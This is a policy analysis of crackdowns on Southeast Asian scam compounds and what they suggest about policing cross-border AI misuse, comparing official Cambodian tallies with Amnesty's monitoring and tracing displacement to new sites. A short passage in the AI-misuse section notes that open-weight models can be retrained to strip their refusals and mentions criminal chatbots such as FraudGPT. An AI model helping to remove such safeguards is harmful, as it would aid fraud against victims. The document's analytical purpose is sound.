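# What enforcement against scam compounds teaches about policing cross-border AI misuse

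## Scam compounds, the measures used against them, and AI misuse across borders

A scam compound is a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud for an organised criminal group. The fraud victims live all over the world. According to the UN Human Rights Office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), satellite images and reports from the ground place 74 per cent of the compounds in the Mekong region of South-East Asia, chiefly in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos.

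Scam compounds in Southeast Asia grew out of gambling. Chinese criminal groups had put billions of dollars into casinos and hotels there, and when Covid-19 kept gamblers away, they used the empty buildings for fraud, according to *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Since 2023, governments have responded with sanctions, extradition requests and diplomatic pressure, Thailand has cut power and internet lines running across its border, and technology companies have closed accounts.

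Scam compounds operate in one country and target victims in several others, using social media accounts, phone lines and payment services run by companies based elsewhere. Police face a similar problem when people misuse AI models from abroad. Enforcement against AI misuse is newer, so the compounds offer a longer record of what works.

### How a compound works

GI-TOC's *Scam Centres* (2026), a policy brief from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime in Geneva, attributes the spread of this kind of fraud to six "force multipliers" (people, technology, money, political protection, networks and geopolitics), each of which ties a local site to resources from elsewhere. The brief covers scam centres of every size, from prison cells and rented flats to compounds, the largest kind.

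Recruiters for scam compounds advertise jobs in sales, customer service or hospitality, hold video interviews and typing tests, and often reach applicants through a friend. Of the 19 survivors UN researchers interviewed in 2025, about three-quarters had found the job through someone they trusted. When workers arrive, managers typically take their passports before showing them a contract. One Bangladeshi man had to sign up for 18 months and promise the company $200,000 in profit. Workers who miss their targets run up fines that turn into debt, and they face beatings or days in a dark room. Managers also sell workers to other compounds and demand ransoms from their families, in one case $30,000.

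*Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) reports that traffickers bring in most of the workers, while some career criminals come by choice and others come by choice and then find that they cannot leave. Its interviews with 19 people who got out and agreed to talk cannot establish what share of the workforce is captive. The paper also uses testimony and site visits to describe a typical compound. Cameras face inward, and a wall with barbed wire surrounds offices full of computers and phones, dormitories, punishment rooms, and shops and clinics where a single painkiller can cost $50.

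The compounds are best known for romance and investment scams, or "pig-butchering". Workers message huge numbers of strangers, sometimes through SIM boxes, devices that make thousands of texts or calls appear to come from local numbers. They patiently befriend or court whoever replies, often following a standard manual. In time they suggest an investment, usually in cryptocurrency, on a fake trading site that shows a rising balance. The victim pays in more, perhaps with borrowed money, until the scammer cuts contact. Other victims respond to advertisements. Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne, and his wife clicked on one for a low-risk pension investment. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, a UN News report, describes how they then dealt with a man who had a British accent and was fluent in market vocabulary, and lost more than $2.5 million.

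A new scam operation can buy scripts, victims' data, fake trading sites and face-swapping software online, an arrangement that criminologists call crime-as-a-service. Many of the sellers trade on guarantee marketplaces, which are usually on Telegram and hold payments in escrow.

Scam operations also pay others to launder their money. The victim's money goes into a mule account, a bank account that its holder has sold or lent to criminals. It is then converted into cryptocurrency, often a stablecoin (a coin pegged to a currency such as the dollar), passes through a series of digital wallets, and returns to the banking system through brokers. Amerhauser and Thill describe "gateway companies" at the centre of the trade, which match scam operations with the people who control mule accounts and settle disputes when an account holder steals the money.

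A walled site with thousands of workers is harder to hide than a rented flat, and GI-TOC concludes that compounds depend on high-level political protection. The form of protection varies by country. *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), by a study group at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), reports that from 2006 Myanmar's army offered ethnic militias their own zones, open to any illicit business, if they joined it as border guard forces. In Cambodia, the study group found that business figures close to the ruling party controlled many compounds. The government rejects findings of this kind as baseless. Survivors told the UN researchers that operators were warned of raids and hid people beforehand. Gil reports that a logbook from the entertainment rooms at one former centre in Manila listed politicians and police officers as guests.

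When police close one scam site, the others in its network carry on, often in another country. Police in rival states seldom share evidence, and some scammers deliberately pick victims in a country hostile to the one they operate from. GI-TOC reports this practice in Ukraine and Pakistan.

### How large the industry is

In February 2026, the UN Human Rights Office cited estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, which take in about $64 billion a year worldwide, including $43.8 billion in the Mekong region. The dollar figures are less precise than they look.

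These figures trace back to the USIP study group, which multiplied 500,000 workers worldwide by an assumed $350 a day each to get $63.9 billion for 2023. The group based the headcount on Chinese estimates that more than a million people had worked in online gambling in South-East Asia before the pandemic, and assumed that at least half had moved into scams. The $350 follows a method that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had used for Cambodia. The Bangladeshi man's contract, which works out at about $365 a day, gives it some support. But a Thai survivor told the UN researchers of a target of $9,500 a day, and nobody has published a representative sample.

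The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) attributes the whole $43.8 billion regional figure to Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, but in USIP's table those three countries add up to about $39 billion. Thailand and Vietnam, which the table groups under "other countries", may account for the rest. The UN office also describes the $64 billion as profit, whereas USIP had estimated revenue. The Newlines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, prefers a range of $50 billion to $75 billion. The total is probably in the tens of billions, and any more precise figure is guesswork.

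Estimating scam revenue by multiplying the number of workers by a fixed amount per worker makes it harder to judge enforcement, because the estimate does not reflect sanctions that make each worker less profitable or AI tools that make each worker more profitable.

### The measures

Five kinds of measure recur. They differ most in whether they need the cooperation of the host state, the country where the offenders operate.

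A sanctions designation freezes a person's or firm's assets within the sanctioning government's reach and bars that government's nationals from dealing with them. Foreign banks often avoid them too, to protect their own access to the dollar. In December 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together sanctioned nine people and five entities linked to the scam compound industry. Under a related American measure, Section 311, the Treasury can cut off a foreign institution it judges a money-laundering concern from US correspondent banking, the accounts through which foreign banks move dollars.

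Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial. It usually depends on a treaty and on dual criminality, the rule that the act must be a crime in both countries. Host states often deport foreign suspects instead of extraditing them. Prosecutors who need evidence from abroad request it through a separate process called mutual legal assistance.

In a platform takedown, a company closes the accounts, channels or websites that offenders use, under its own rules or at the request of police or a court. The company can act within minutes and without asking the host state. But the offender can usually open another account, and GI-TOC notes that specialised services supply the temporary phone numbers needed to do so.

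A utility cut-off stops the electricity, internet service or fuel that a site depends on. Authorities can use it only where the offenders don't control the supply, as on the Thai border, where compounds in Myanmar used Thai power and networks.

Bilateral pressure means one government using trade, aid, security ties or public criticism to make the host government act, for example by raiding a site, arresting an owner or handing over a suspect. Like extradition, it works only through the host state. Sanctions, takedowns and cut-offs by a neighbour do not depend on the host state, which makes them attractive where officials share in the proceeds.

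### AI misuse across borders

Cross-border AI misuse is the harmful use of an AI model by people outside the country where the harm occurs or the country that supplies the model. It happens in three ways, and a different party can stop each one.

The simplest route is to use a hosted model, which people reach over the internet through its provider. A scammer in Myanmar can ask a commercial chatbot in another country to write love letters in fluent German. CSIS noted that Europol, the EU's police agency, warned early on that models such as ChatGPT would let scammers write more convincing messages, faster and in greater volume. The provider can see the requests and close the account, so this route resembles the abuse of a social media platform.

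An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. The developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used and has no account to close. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Investigators then have to find the person, the rented computer or the harm itself.

Other offenders sell an AI tool to people who could not build one. CSIS describes FraudGPT, a chatbot on the dark web for writing scam pages and phishing emails. Amerhauser and Thill found face-changing software and chatbots on sale in the Telegram markets that serve the compounds. "Nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images, are another example. The seller may run an open-weight model or quietly resell access to a hosted one. Either way, the seller needs advertising, a website and a means of payment to reach and charge customers,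 and other companies can withdraw all three.

Scam compounds already use AI, but nobody knows how much. The UN Human Rights Office lists scripts, translation, deepfakes and the selection of targets among the uses of AI in scam operations. In fieldwork from the first half of 2024, Amerhauser and Thill found that workers mostly typed their own messages or used translation software. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a review from the UN's crime research institute, still found no systematic evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. The comparison between scam compounds and AI misuse therefore rests mainly on their shared geography. Their physical requirements are less alike, since someone with a laptop and a chatbot account doesn't need walls, guards or a protector in a government ministry.

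### Output, outcome and displacement

Output is what enforcers did, such as raids, arrests, listings and closed accounts, while outcome is what changed as a result, such as fewer scams or smaller losses. Governments and companies publish output because they can count it. Operation Red Card 2.0, which Interpol coordinated in sixteen African countries, produced 651 arrests, but that number alone doesn't show whether people lost less money the following month.

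A gap between the two usually comes from displacement, in which offenders switch to another place, platform, supplier or method after enforcement. Lucente judges that displacement, "rather than disruption", was the dominant pattern in the first half of 2026. This is unsurprising because managers can replace freed workers with new recruits, buy their software again and, according to experts interviewed by UN researchers, dismantle and move some operations within 24 hours. When Thailand cut power to border sites in February 2025, some compounds had reportedly already bought generators.

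Some raids achieve little. USIP reports that in August 2022, buses carried large numbers of workers out of known compounds in the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Police raided the same buildings a week later, found only a fraction of the former residents, and charged no leading figure or owner. GI-TOC warns that a crackdown may be staged for foreign governments, or may be a way for officials to renegotiate their share of the proceeds.

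Even when police conduct a raid honestly, the case can stall when they try to file charges. Investigators in Manila told Gil that they had about 36 hours to file charges after entering a compound, far too little time to prove a cybercrime.

A measure can still reduce fraud when scam groups respond by moving. A group that has to move loses working days and the victims it was still deceiving, and it must bribe a new set of officials. If these setbacks are large enough, total fraud falls even though no boss goes to prison. Different kinds of evidence can show whether this happens for different measures.

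| Evidence | Measures it can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official tallies of raids, arrests and deportations | Host-state crackdowns, bilateral pressure | Counts output, and the government under pressure does the counting |
| Field monitoring by researchers and journalists | Crackdowns, utility cut-offs | Sees large sites better than small ones |
| Case histories | Bilateral pressure, utility cut-offs | Several causes act at once |
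| Court records | Extradition, asset seizure | Covers only suspects who reached a court |
| Payment data from public blockchains | Sanctions, marketplace bans | Misses cash and most bank transfers |
| Company removal counts and victims' reported losses | Platform takedowns | Removals are output; many victims never report |
| Before-and-after studies of other online criminal markets | Takedowns, arrests | The markets differ from compounds |
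| AI companies' reports | Account closures on hosted models | Each company sees only its own service |
| Lawsuits, arrests and national blocks over AI misuse | Action against sellers of AI tools | Few cases, most of them recent |

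## Official tallies and independent monitoring of Cambodia's crackdown

In July 2025 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, signed a nine-point order for a nationwide campaign against online scams, after years of foreign pressure. He assigned tasks to provincial authorities, the police, the courts and the gambling regulator, and warned officials that they could lose their posts for failing to act. The government first planned to finish by April 2026, then extended the campaign.

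Cambodian officials have published counts of the raids, closures, arrests and deportations in the crackdown. Outside monitors have visited sites, interviewed former workers and collected videos. The fullest of the monitors' studies is Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), which covers July 2025 to April 2026.

### The government's figures

Amnesty found no official source that compiled the campaign's results, so it pieced together a timeline from scattered statements. The first four rows below come from that timeline. The last two come from *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a feature by the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, and from CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026).

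| Date of claim | Sites | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Raids at nearly 140 | More than 3,000 arrested |
| December 2025 | Raids at 118 | 4,983 arrested, 4,039 deported |
| 23 March 2026 | 236 shut, 91 of them casino-based | No total given |
| 23 April 2026 | Action in more than 250 "cases" | 1,089 suspects before the courts, 13,039 deported |
| 18 August 2026 | 751 acted against, 605 shut | 21,666 foreigners processed for repatriation |
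| 28 August 2026 | Over 700 shut | Over 3,400 in custody awaiting trial |

These claims do not form a consistent series. The reported number of raided locations fell between July and December 2025, which a running total cannot do. In February 2026 the *Khmer Times*, a government-friendly newspaper, cited officials as reporting more than 110,000 deportations, but a senior minister gave a figure of 11,000 on 1 April. The April figure of 250 referred to action against "cases", though it is usually repeated as 250 centres shut. The government's count of 13,039 deportations starts in January 2025, six months before the campaign began. For August, either police closed about a hundred sites in four weeks or the later claim repeats the number of sites they had acted against.

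The largest official figure, and the hardest to interpret, is the government's count of 241,888 people who left Cambodia "voluntarily" between mid-January and 19 April 2026. DW reported a similar official figure of more than 210,000 departed "suspected foreign scammers". If all 241,888 were scammers, they would equal about four-fifths of the UN Human Rights Office's minimum estimate of the global scam workforce, so either many of them had other jobs or that estimate is far too low.

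Outsiders cannot check the closures, because the government has not published a full list of the sites. They also cannot tell whether a "location" is a walled compound or a rented flat. If a compound's operation moves into thirty flats, police can record thirty closures even if the workforce stays the same.

Most of the people in the tallies had low-level roles in the industry. Of the 4,983 people arrested by December 2025, officials described 168, about 3 per cent, as suspected ringleaders or accomplices. By April the government had deported roughly twelve foreigners for every suspect it had sent to court. Amnesty found no public information on convictions, sentences or the roles of the accused.

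### Amnesty's study

Amnesty's researchers visited 75 of the 86 compounds on their list between June and December 2025. Where they could, they circled each site and noted walls, razor wire, cameras and guards. By April 2026 they had also interviewed 73 people from 20 of the compounds and reviewed the records of groups that help workers escape. They matched testimony, photographs and social media videos to satellite images to locate each event.

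Amnesty counts a state intervention when it has credible evidence that police or other officials entered a compound to rescue someone, make an arrest or investigate. This is a generous test, since one arrest is enough whether or not the compound closed. Amnesty found interventions at 24 of the 86 compounds. At seven more, large numbers of people escaped or left with no police reported at the time. The remaining 55 had no known intervention or mass departure.

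Amnesty reports evidence of intervention at 24 of 86 compounds, which is 28 per cent, not the 25 per cent it states. Its annex, however, lists 68 compounds without such evidence, which would leave only 18. Counting the annex's entries individually also gives about 18 official visits with a clear date inside the study period. The total approaches 24 only if it includes doubtful entries, such as a site that police probably entered before the crackdown began and another that they entered on 6 May 2026, after the study period. The share is therefore between 21 and 28 per cent. Of the 53 compounds that Amnesty had already profiled in June 2025, a month before the campaign, about 13 have dated visits in the annex.

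Some press reports misread the larger total. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) described 86 compounds as "operating" in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. Amnesty's 86 are places it believes were scam compounds at some point between 2022 and 2026, and its annex marks a few as abandoned. The rise from 53 reflects another year of searching. Some of the 33 additions may be newly opened compounds, but Amnesty did not measure how many had opened or closed.

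Amnesty itself points out that a lack of evidence does not mean no raid took place. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) dropped that caveat and reported that the government had intervened at only 24 locations. Amnesty's site visits ended in December 2025, but the most intensive phase of the crackdown, which officials called "XXL", began in February 2026. For those months the researchers relied on interviews, news reports and videos, and probably missed some raids.

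The government made such gaps more likely. In February 2026 military police detained Mech Dara, a Cambodian reporter known for investigating scam compounds, and forced him to delete photographs of two of them. Police arrested two other reporters who had alleged that a compound in Takeo province was still running. By publishing no list of sites and detaining people who photograph them, the government also loses the means to prove its own successes.

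Amnesty wrote to the government on 30 April 2026 with the locations of all the compounds and received no answer before publication. Officials have defended the campaign elsewhere. Chhay Sinarith, the senior minister who runs it, conceded that scams had damaged the country's standing but mainly blamed foreign masterminds (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Deploys Full-Scale Offensive Against Transnational Cyber Scam Syndicates, Senior Minister Confirms*, 2026). An August editorial, Agence Kampuchea Presse's *RGC Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scams, Records Significant Results* (2026), cited the law against technology-enabled scams that Cambodia enacted in April 2026.

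### Raids that left compounds running

Amnesty found that abuse continued at three of the 24 compounds after officials had been there. At one in the mountains of Mondulkiri province, which Amnesty calls MD02, police arrived with a photographer on 22 July 2025 and arrested 149 foreigners. The published pictures match two sections of the site. A Venezuelan and a Colombian told Amnesty that managers were holding them in a third section, which the police never entered, and they recognised people they knew in the news photographs. On later visits, Amnesty's researchers saw dozens of guards, and people still living in the third section.

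Aid groups had received requests for rescue from KA03, a compound on Bokor mountain, since January 2025. Police raided it in August, after the death of a young South Korean man, probably following torture, had become news in South Korea. Police never confirmed which compound had held him. KA03 kept running after the raid. Three men told Amnesty that they were held there until November, when the guards, expecting another raid, burned what they could and fled.

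The third site, SI01 in Sihanoukville, shows that even a large raid may not end abuse. Police detained 2,910 foreigners there in October 2025, after a protest by Pakistani and Bangladeshi nationals. In November an aid group recorded the rescue of three more people from the site. The count of three sites is a minimum, because Amnesty learned of later abuse only where somebody got out and talked.

### Moves ahead of the police

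Amnesty also documented four transfers in which managers apparently moved workers, and in one case guards, to keep them away from police.

| From | To | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBK02 | MD02 | Mid-2025 | Two survivors |
| TK01, Takeo | PV01, Prey Veng | July 2025 | Witnesses who saw buses; a guard's own videos |
| PV01 | TBK02 | January 2026 | One survivor |
| CT01, on the border with Vietnam | BM02, near the Thai border | Early 2026 | Two survivors and their photographs |

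Managers moved some workers out of TBK02 in mid-2025 and brought others in six months later. PV01 probably took in the Takeo operation in July and sent people away in January. Only the move from TK01 to PV01 has support from material not produced for Amnesty. In a series of posts, a security guard filmed himself first at one compound and then at the other.

Eight survivors said that guards or managers had told them the police were coming. Amnesty infers that someone in the police had probably tipped off the managers. That is plausible, but the government had publicly announced its campaign and set a deadline, so managers had reason to worry even without an informer. At KA02, for example, managers told everyone to leave in mid-January 2026, nearly four weeks before police arrived, which general fear explains as well as a leak does.

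Other evidence is harder to explain innocently. One survivor said cars with military plates escorted the group across the country from CT01 to BM02. Eight survivors described police coming regularly to PV01 to visit, drink coffee or remove bodies. NYSEAN's summary of local reporting, *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers*, cites residents who said they saw many workers leave before the authorities arrived. In The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026), Julia Dickson of CSIS called most of the crackdowns "quite performative" and said key people may be warned first.

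The gambling regulator's records are separate evidence of the state's intentions. Hun Manet had told the regulator to keep scams, torture and trafficking out of licensed casinos. In December 2025 and January 2026, during the campaign, the regulator recognised building plans for 16 casinos that Amnesty had linked to known compounds. Two of the casinos belonged to a company whose former chairman Cambodian authorities charged in January with aggravated fraud and money laundering. In April the secretariat running the campaign promised to use Amnesty's findings in its investigations, but when Amnesty published, it knew of no casino on its list that had lost its licence in 2026. The state news agency reported in August that, across the whole sector, 195 casinos had been investigated, 20 licences revoked and 29 suspended.

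### From compounds to hotels and flats

On 28 August 2026 the government announced that Cambodia no longer hosted any online scam compounds, as reported in ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). On 22 September, after a police operation against scam centres in Phnom Penh, journalists at the city's police headquarters tried out AI image-manipulation software. By late September the government's claim had narrowed. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) reported an official's claim that "large-scale" compounds had been eradicated, along with a government promise to go after the people in charge. The August and late-September claims can both be true if "compound" means only a large walled site.

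The wording matters because the industry was already shrinking its sites. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, saw signs that compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. Dickson described a similar shift away from the big compounds on the borders. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) uses police reports, job advertisements and interviews to trace where the bosses went. Many moved into hotels, restaurants and flats in Cambodia, and others went to Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Nigeria and Croatia.

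In October 2026, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen with running a romance scam from a rented hotel since June. The group had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. It hired almost no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims so that it would not attract the local police. Police estimate that it took about $2 million. The investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam now costs less than $4,000 to start, because the services it needs are for sale on Telegram. In Sri Lanka, police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners over alleged cybercrime by May 2026, and researchers there attributed the increase to groups relocating from Cambodia and Myanmar.

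In July 2026 Hun Manet vowed to make Cambodia "not worth staying" in for scammers (South China Morning Post, *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia 'not worth staying' for scammers*, 2026). A host state that drives scammers out has solved its own problem, but people who lose money to scammers in Thanh Hoa are no better off.

Both kinds of evidence are also weaker for small sites. Amnesty identifies compounds partly by razor wire, internal checkpoints and caged windows, which a flat with fifteen laptops does not have. Satellite images show walls and new buildings but not who works inside. Data on electricity use or rents might show whether large sites had emptied and where demand had gone, but neither the government nor Amnesty used such data.

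Official and independent accounts agree that the big compounds were severely disrupted, mostly between December 2025 and April 2026. Amnesty recorded mass releases, evacuations or escapes at 16 sites and thinks enforcement probably played a part even where no police appeared. The Takeo compound is now an immigration detention centre. *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026) describes luxury towers in Phnom Penh with entire floors deserted after raids. A campaign staged purely for foreign diplomats would not have emptied so many buildings.

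Accounts differ on whom the crackdown hurt. Operators lost premises, staff and working days to raids and the fear of raids. Only a few owners were arrested, including the tycoon Chen Zhi, who was arrested and deported in January 2026. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) found hardly any arrests of the powerful Cambodians whom the United States has linked to the industry. Protection is the obvious explanation, and the casino approvals and military plates support it. Lack of capacity also explains some failures, since police near Bokor mountain admitted in February that they were overwhelmed. Either way, foreign governments that press a host state to act can expect it to clear buildings long before it prosecutes their owners.

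### What happened to the workers who left

The people who walked out of the compounds seldom received help from the state. Cambodia's 2015 guidelines tell officials to treat possible trafficking victims as victims until they have investigated. In February 2026 the information minister, Neth Pheaktra, said that officials screened everyone and gave victims shelter, medical care and help to go home. Amnesty reports that officials had recognized none of its 73 interviewees as victims, though all of them met the international definition of trafficking.

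That finding is weak because most of the 73 had escaped or left on their own, and most had not yet spoken to any official, so officials could hardly have screened them. However, aid groups that deal with far more people described the same pattern to Amnesty and said the usual result was immigration detention of up to three months. In April 2026, Cambodia had one shelter that took people from scam compounds, with room for about 100. Cuts in American aid the year before had weakened the charities that might have run others.

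Immigration officers fined departing workers for overstaying their visas, although captors had often kept the workers' passports, and some borrowed money to pay. When officers reached TBK02 in January 2026, they told a Ugandan man and the others there to leave or face arrest, without asking how they came to be there. In the border town of Poipet, a Moroccan man said that an officer recovered his passport from the compound, then took his watch and all his money as payment. Four Thais told Amnesty that police there told them to pay, face charges or call their "employer" to collect them. Thai authorities have prosecuted some returning workers for crossing the border illegally and for scam offences committed under duress.

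Mahtani reported that thousands of foreign workers were stranded in Phnom Penh by June 2026. Mark Taylor, a consultant who formerly worked for the US aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that scam bosses were recruiting from among them because they already knew how to run a slow investment scam, and that some, living in miserable conditions, were considering the offers. Ugandans who had made it home told researchers that Chinese bosses offered indebted returnees large joining bonuses to start again in Madagascar.

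## Case histories of pressure on Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia

Several governments were pressing Cambodia when it began clearing its compounds, so it is hard to tell whose pressure led it to act. Other episodes in the region are a little easier to interpret, because fewer governments were involved or one armed group seized the territory from another partway through.

### China and northern Myanmar, 2023

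In 2023 many of Myanmar's scam compounds stood along its northern border with China, and the scammers in them were increasingly stealing from Chinese citizens. China pressed Min Aung Hlaing, the general who had seized power in 2021, to shut the compounds. He had not responded by September, USIP reports, so China turned to the armed groups that held the border.

The crackdown started in Wa State, a territory that an ethnic army runs independently. The Wa expelled 1,207 people to China in mid-September. China then issued warrants for two senior officials related to the Wa leader and detained his nephew, the deputy commander of the Wa army, during a visit to China. The Wa raided more than 40 compounds and handed over 4,000 people, along with tens of thousands of computers and phones, according to USIP.

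In neighboring Kokang, a small zone around the town of Laukkai, China's pressure failed. A militia led by a few wealthy families ran Kokang and protected its compounds. Myanmar's military had installed the militia in 2009, after driving out an ethnic army called the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA). The military relied on the militia to hold the border, so acting against the families would have meant attacking its own ally.

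On 27 October 2023 the MNDAA and two allied armies launched an offensive, Operation 1027. *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics* (Peng, 2026), based on fieldwork on both of the Myanmar borders where scam compounds operate, quotes the MNDAA's promise that day to strike the "telecom-fraud militias" and recover Kokang. The rebels captured Chinshwehaw, Kokang's main crossing into China, and by January 2024 they held Laukkai.

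Accounts differ on how far China backed the rebels. Tower, in *China’s acquiescence to Myanmar’s military regime fuels foreigner butchering scam epidemic*, writes that China supported the offensive and that its police were already collecting evidence in Kokang when the rebels began their final push. The Diplomat (2023), however, interpreted China's November warrants for the Ming family, one of the Kokang clans, as tacit support, and cited rebel spokespeople who said that China had never directly asked them to stop. The MNDAA also had its own reasons to fight. It had tried to retake Kokang in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and might have tried again even if there had been no scam operations there.

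Myanmar's military began to cooperate once it was losing. On 16 November it announced that it had arrested three members of the Ming family to hand over to China (Myanmar Digital News, 2023). In December China issued ten more warrants, including one for Bai Suocheng, Kokang's former leader, who had sat in parliament for the pro-military party, according to Radio Free Asia's *China issues warrants for 10 people in Myanmar’s Kokang region*. In January the military handed over Bai, two of his children and the heads of two other families. Four people on China's list were still at large, according to The Record's *Crime bosses behind Myanmar cyber ‘fraud dens’ handed over to Chinese government*.

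Far more workers than bosses were sent back. OCCRP's *Myanmar hands over 31,000 telecom scammers to China* reported that count in late 2023. About a year later, USIP's *Myanmar Scam Hubs Revive Fast After China Eases Pressure on Junta* put the number returned from Kokang at 45,000 Chinese and some 4,000 others, and credited the rebels with most of the returns.

Scamming in Kokang collapsed, and within four months the MNDAA had reopened the Chinshwehaw crossing and was reportedly keeping 70 per cent of the tax on trade there. The operators who escaped went south. By April 2024, residents of Shwe Kokko, a scam city on the Thai border, were telling reporters that many Chinese operators had arrived from Laukkai and that work had resumed after a lull (Karen News, *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko*, 2024).

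China's own policy also changed, in January 2024 according to Tower and in April according to USIP. Both say it changed because China had begun to fear the collapse of Myanmar's military government. China gave a medal to the general in charge of Myanmar's police work, agreed to set up a joint police centre, and pressed the rebels who had cleared Kokang to stop advancing.

### The Thai-Myanmar border, 2025

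In January 2025 a fake film job lured the Chinese actor Wang Xing to a compound on the Thai-Myanmar border. His girlfriend raised the alarm online, senior Chinese police took up the case, and he was free within days. Chinese arrivals in Thailand fell 30 per cent between January and September, which CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines* attributes to fear of scams and trafficking. The loss of tourists was a heavy enough penalty that China did not have to threaten Thailand.

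Thailand had no authority over the compounds, which stood across the Moei River in Myanmar's Myawaddy township. Most, including Shwe Kokko and KK Park, operated under Saw Chit Thu's militia, the Karen Border Guard Force, which became the Karen National Army (KNA) in 2024. A second militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), guarded others. USIP researchers had estimated Shwe Kokko's profits at $192 million a year, which Saw Chit Thu's militia and Myanmar's military split equally.

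The military could not have disciplined Chit Thu even if it had wanted to. In April 2024 the Karen National Union, a rebel movement, captured the army's main base in Myawaddy, and Chit Thu's men helped the army return. USIP argues that from then on the army depended on him for its remaining foothold on the Thai border.

Thailand controlled the compounds' supplies of electricity, internet and fuel, and cut them off in February 2025. Operators found substitutes for each. They replaced the internet lines with Starlink satellite dishes, and The Japan Times (2025) described images showing nearly 80 on a single roof. For power they used generators and, later, some solar panels. Generators need diesel, so the fuel ban should have hurt, but Thai border officers told Peng in December 2025 that they had too few people to watch the whole river. Satellite images show that small landing points near Shwe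 Kokko were in use throughout 2018 to 2026. Peng observes that border controls generally catch people more easily than goods, because a guard can question and hold a person, while fuel can go by another route.

More than 7,000 workers left the Myawaddy compounds in early 2025. The cuts, Chinese diplomacy and raids on the Myanmar side happened within a few weeks of each other, so nobody can say which freed the workers. The militia also had its own reasons to let people go. USIP had described how Chit Thu's men demanded public thanks for "rescuing" workers from compounds they themselves guarded. After the releases, a senior Thai police official estimated that up to 100,000 people might still be working along the border. If that is roughly right, about one worker in fifteen got out.

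Builders were back at several compounds within weeks. C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses satellite images, found that 14 of the 21 Myawaddy compounds it checked had expanded or gained new buildings during 2025 (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, Associated Press). The count measures only construction, and a new dormitory may stand empty, but the building suggests that operators expected to keep the compounds, since they rarely pay for dormitories they expect to lose.

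### KK Park and Shwe Kokko

On 20 October 2025 Myanmar's state media announced a raid on KK Park, and weeks of demolition followed. The government was then preparing for elections and under pressure from China and the United States. By 13 December it claimed to have demolished 413 buildings, with 222 remaining.

Counts from satellite images were lower. AFP's *Images show Myanmar scam hub, notorious in South-East Asia, largely standing* (2025) found recent damage to about 100 buildings, a quarter of the complex, by 9 November. Myanmar Witness, a project of the Centre for Information Resilience in London, counted 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged in the first wave of demolition, often with floors and ceilings intact. Demolition continued after both counts, which explains some of the gap, but on 4 December most buildings still appeared wholly or partly intact.

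The raid emptied KK Park for a time. Eric Heintz of the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, told Kinetz that nobody could restart there at the same scale. But in mid-2026 an investigator who tracks the compounds told Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell (2026), in *Scam centres growing ‘exponentially’ despite Myanmar crackdown*, that KK Park was still operating. Only about 1,500 of its perhaps 25,000 workers had left through official channels in Thailand by December. One Filipina worker said her company moved dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound and immediately resumed defrauding older American men.

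A month later, the KNU stormed Shunda Park, a compound of about 3,000 people in DKBA territory. Myanmar's military had crushed computers with a steamroller at KK Park, but the KNU collected phones, bank cards and hard drives and gave them to Thailand. FBI staff helped examine them there, and American prosecutors brought a case against two alleged managers. But the KNU's record is mixed. Peng cites reporting that KNU-owned companies had leased land to the syndicates at KK Park, with senior KNU figures signing as witnesses. Scam groups that the KNU drove out of one Myawaddy village also began building in another under DKBA control, according to Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026).

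The crackdown reached Shwe Kokko in May 2026. The military, with help from Chit Thu's militia, declared 322 buildings there illegal and demolished 77 by late July. Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko* (2026) could not match ten of the reported demolitions to real buildings. It also found eleven destroyed buildings that officials had not listed, and AI-edited pictures in the official coverage. Fifty-seven of the 77 were luxury riverside villas. The government published no evidence tying individual buildings to scams.

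By September, Chit Thu's militia was hiring local drivers to take operators every day, under armed escort, from Shwe Kokko to a new complex further up the border. Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reports that the militia had bought the land in 2023 and started building in 2025. Work on the new site had therefore begun before the first villa was demolished.

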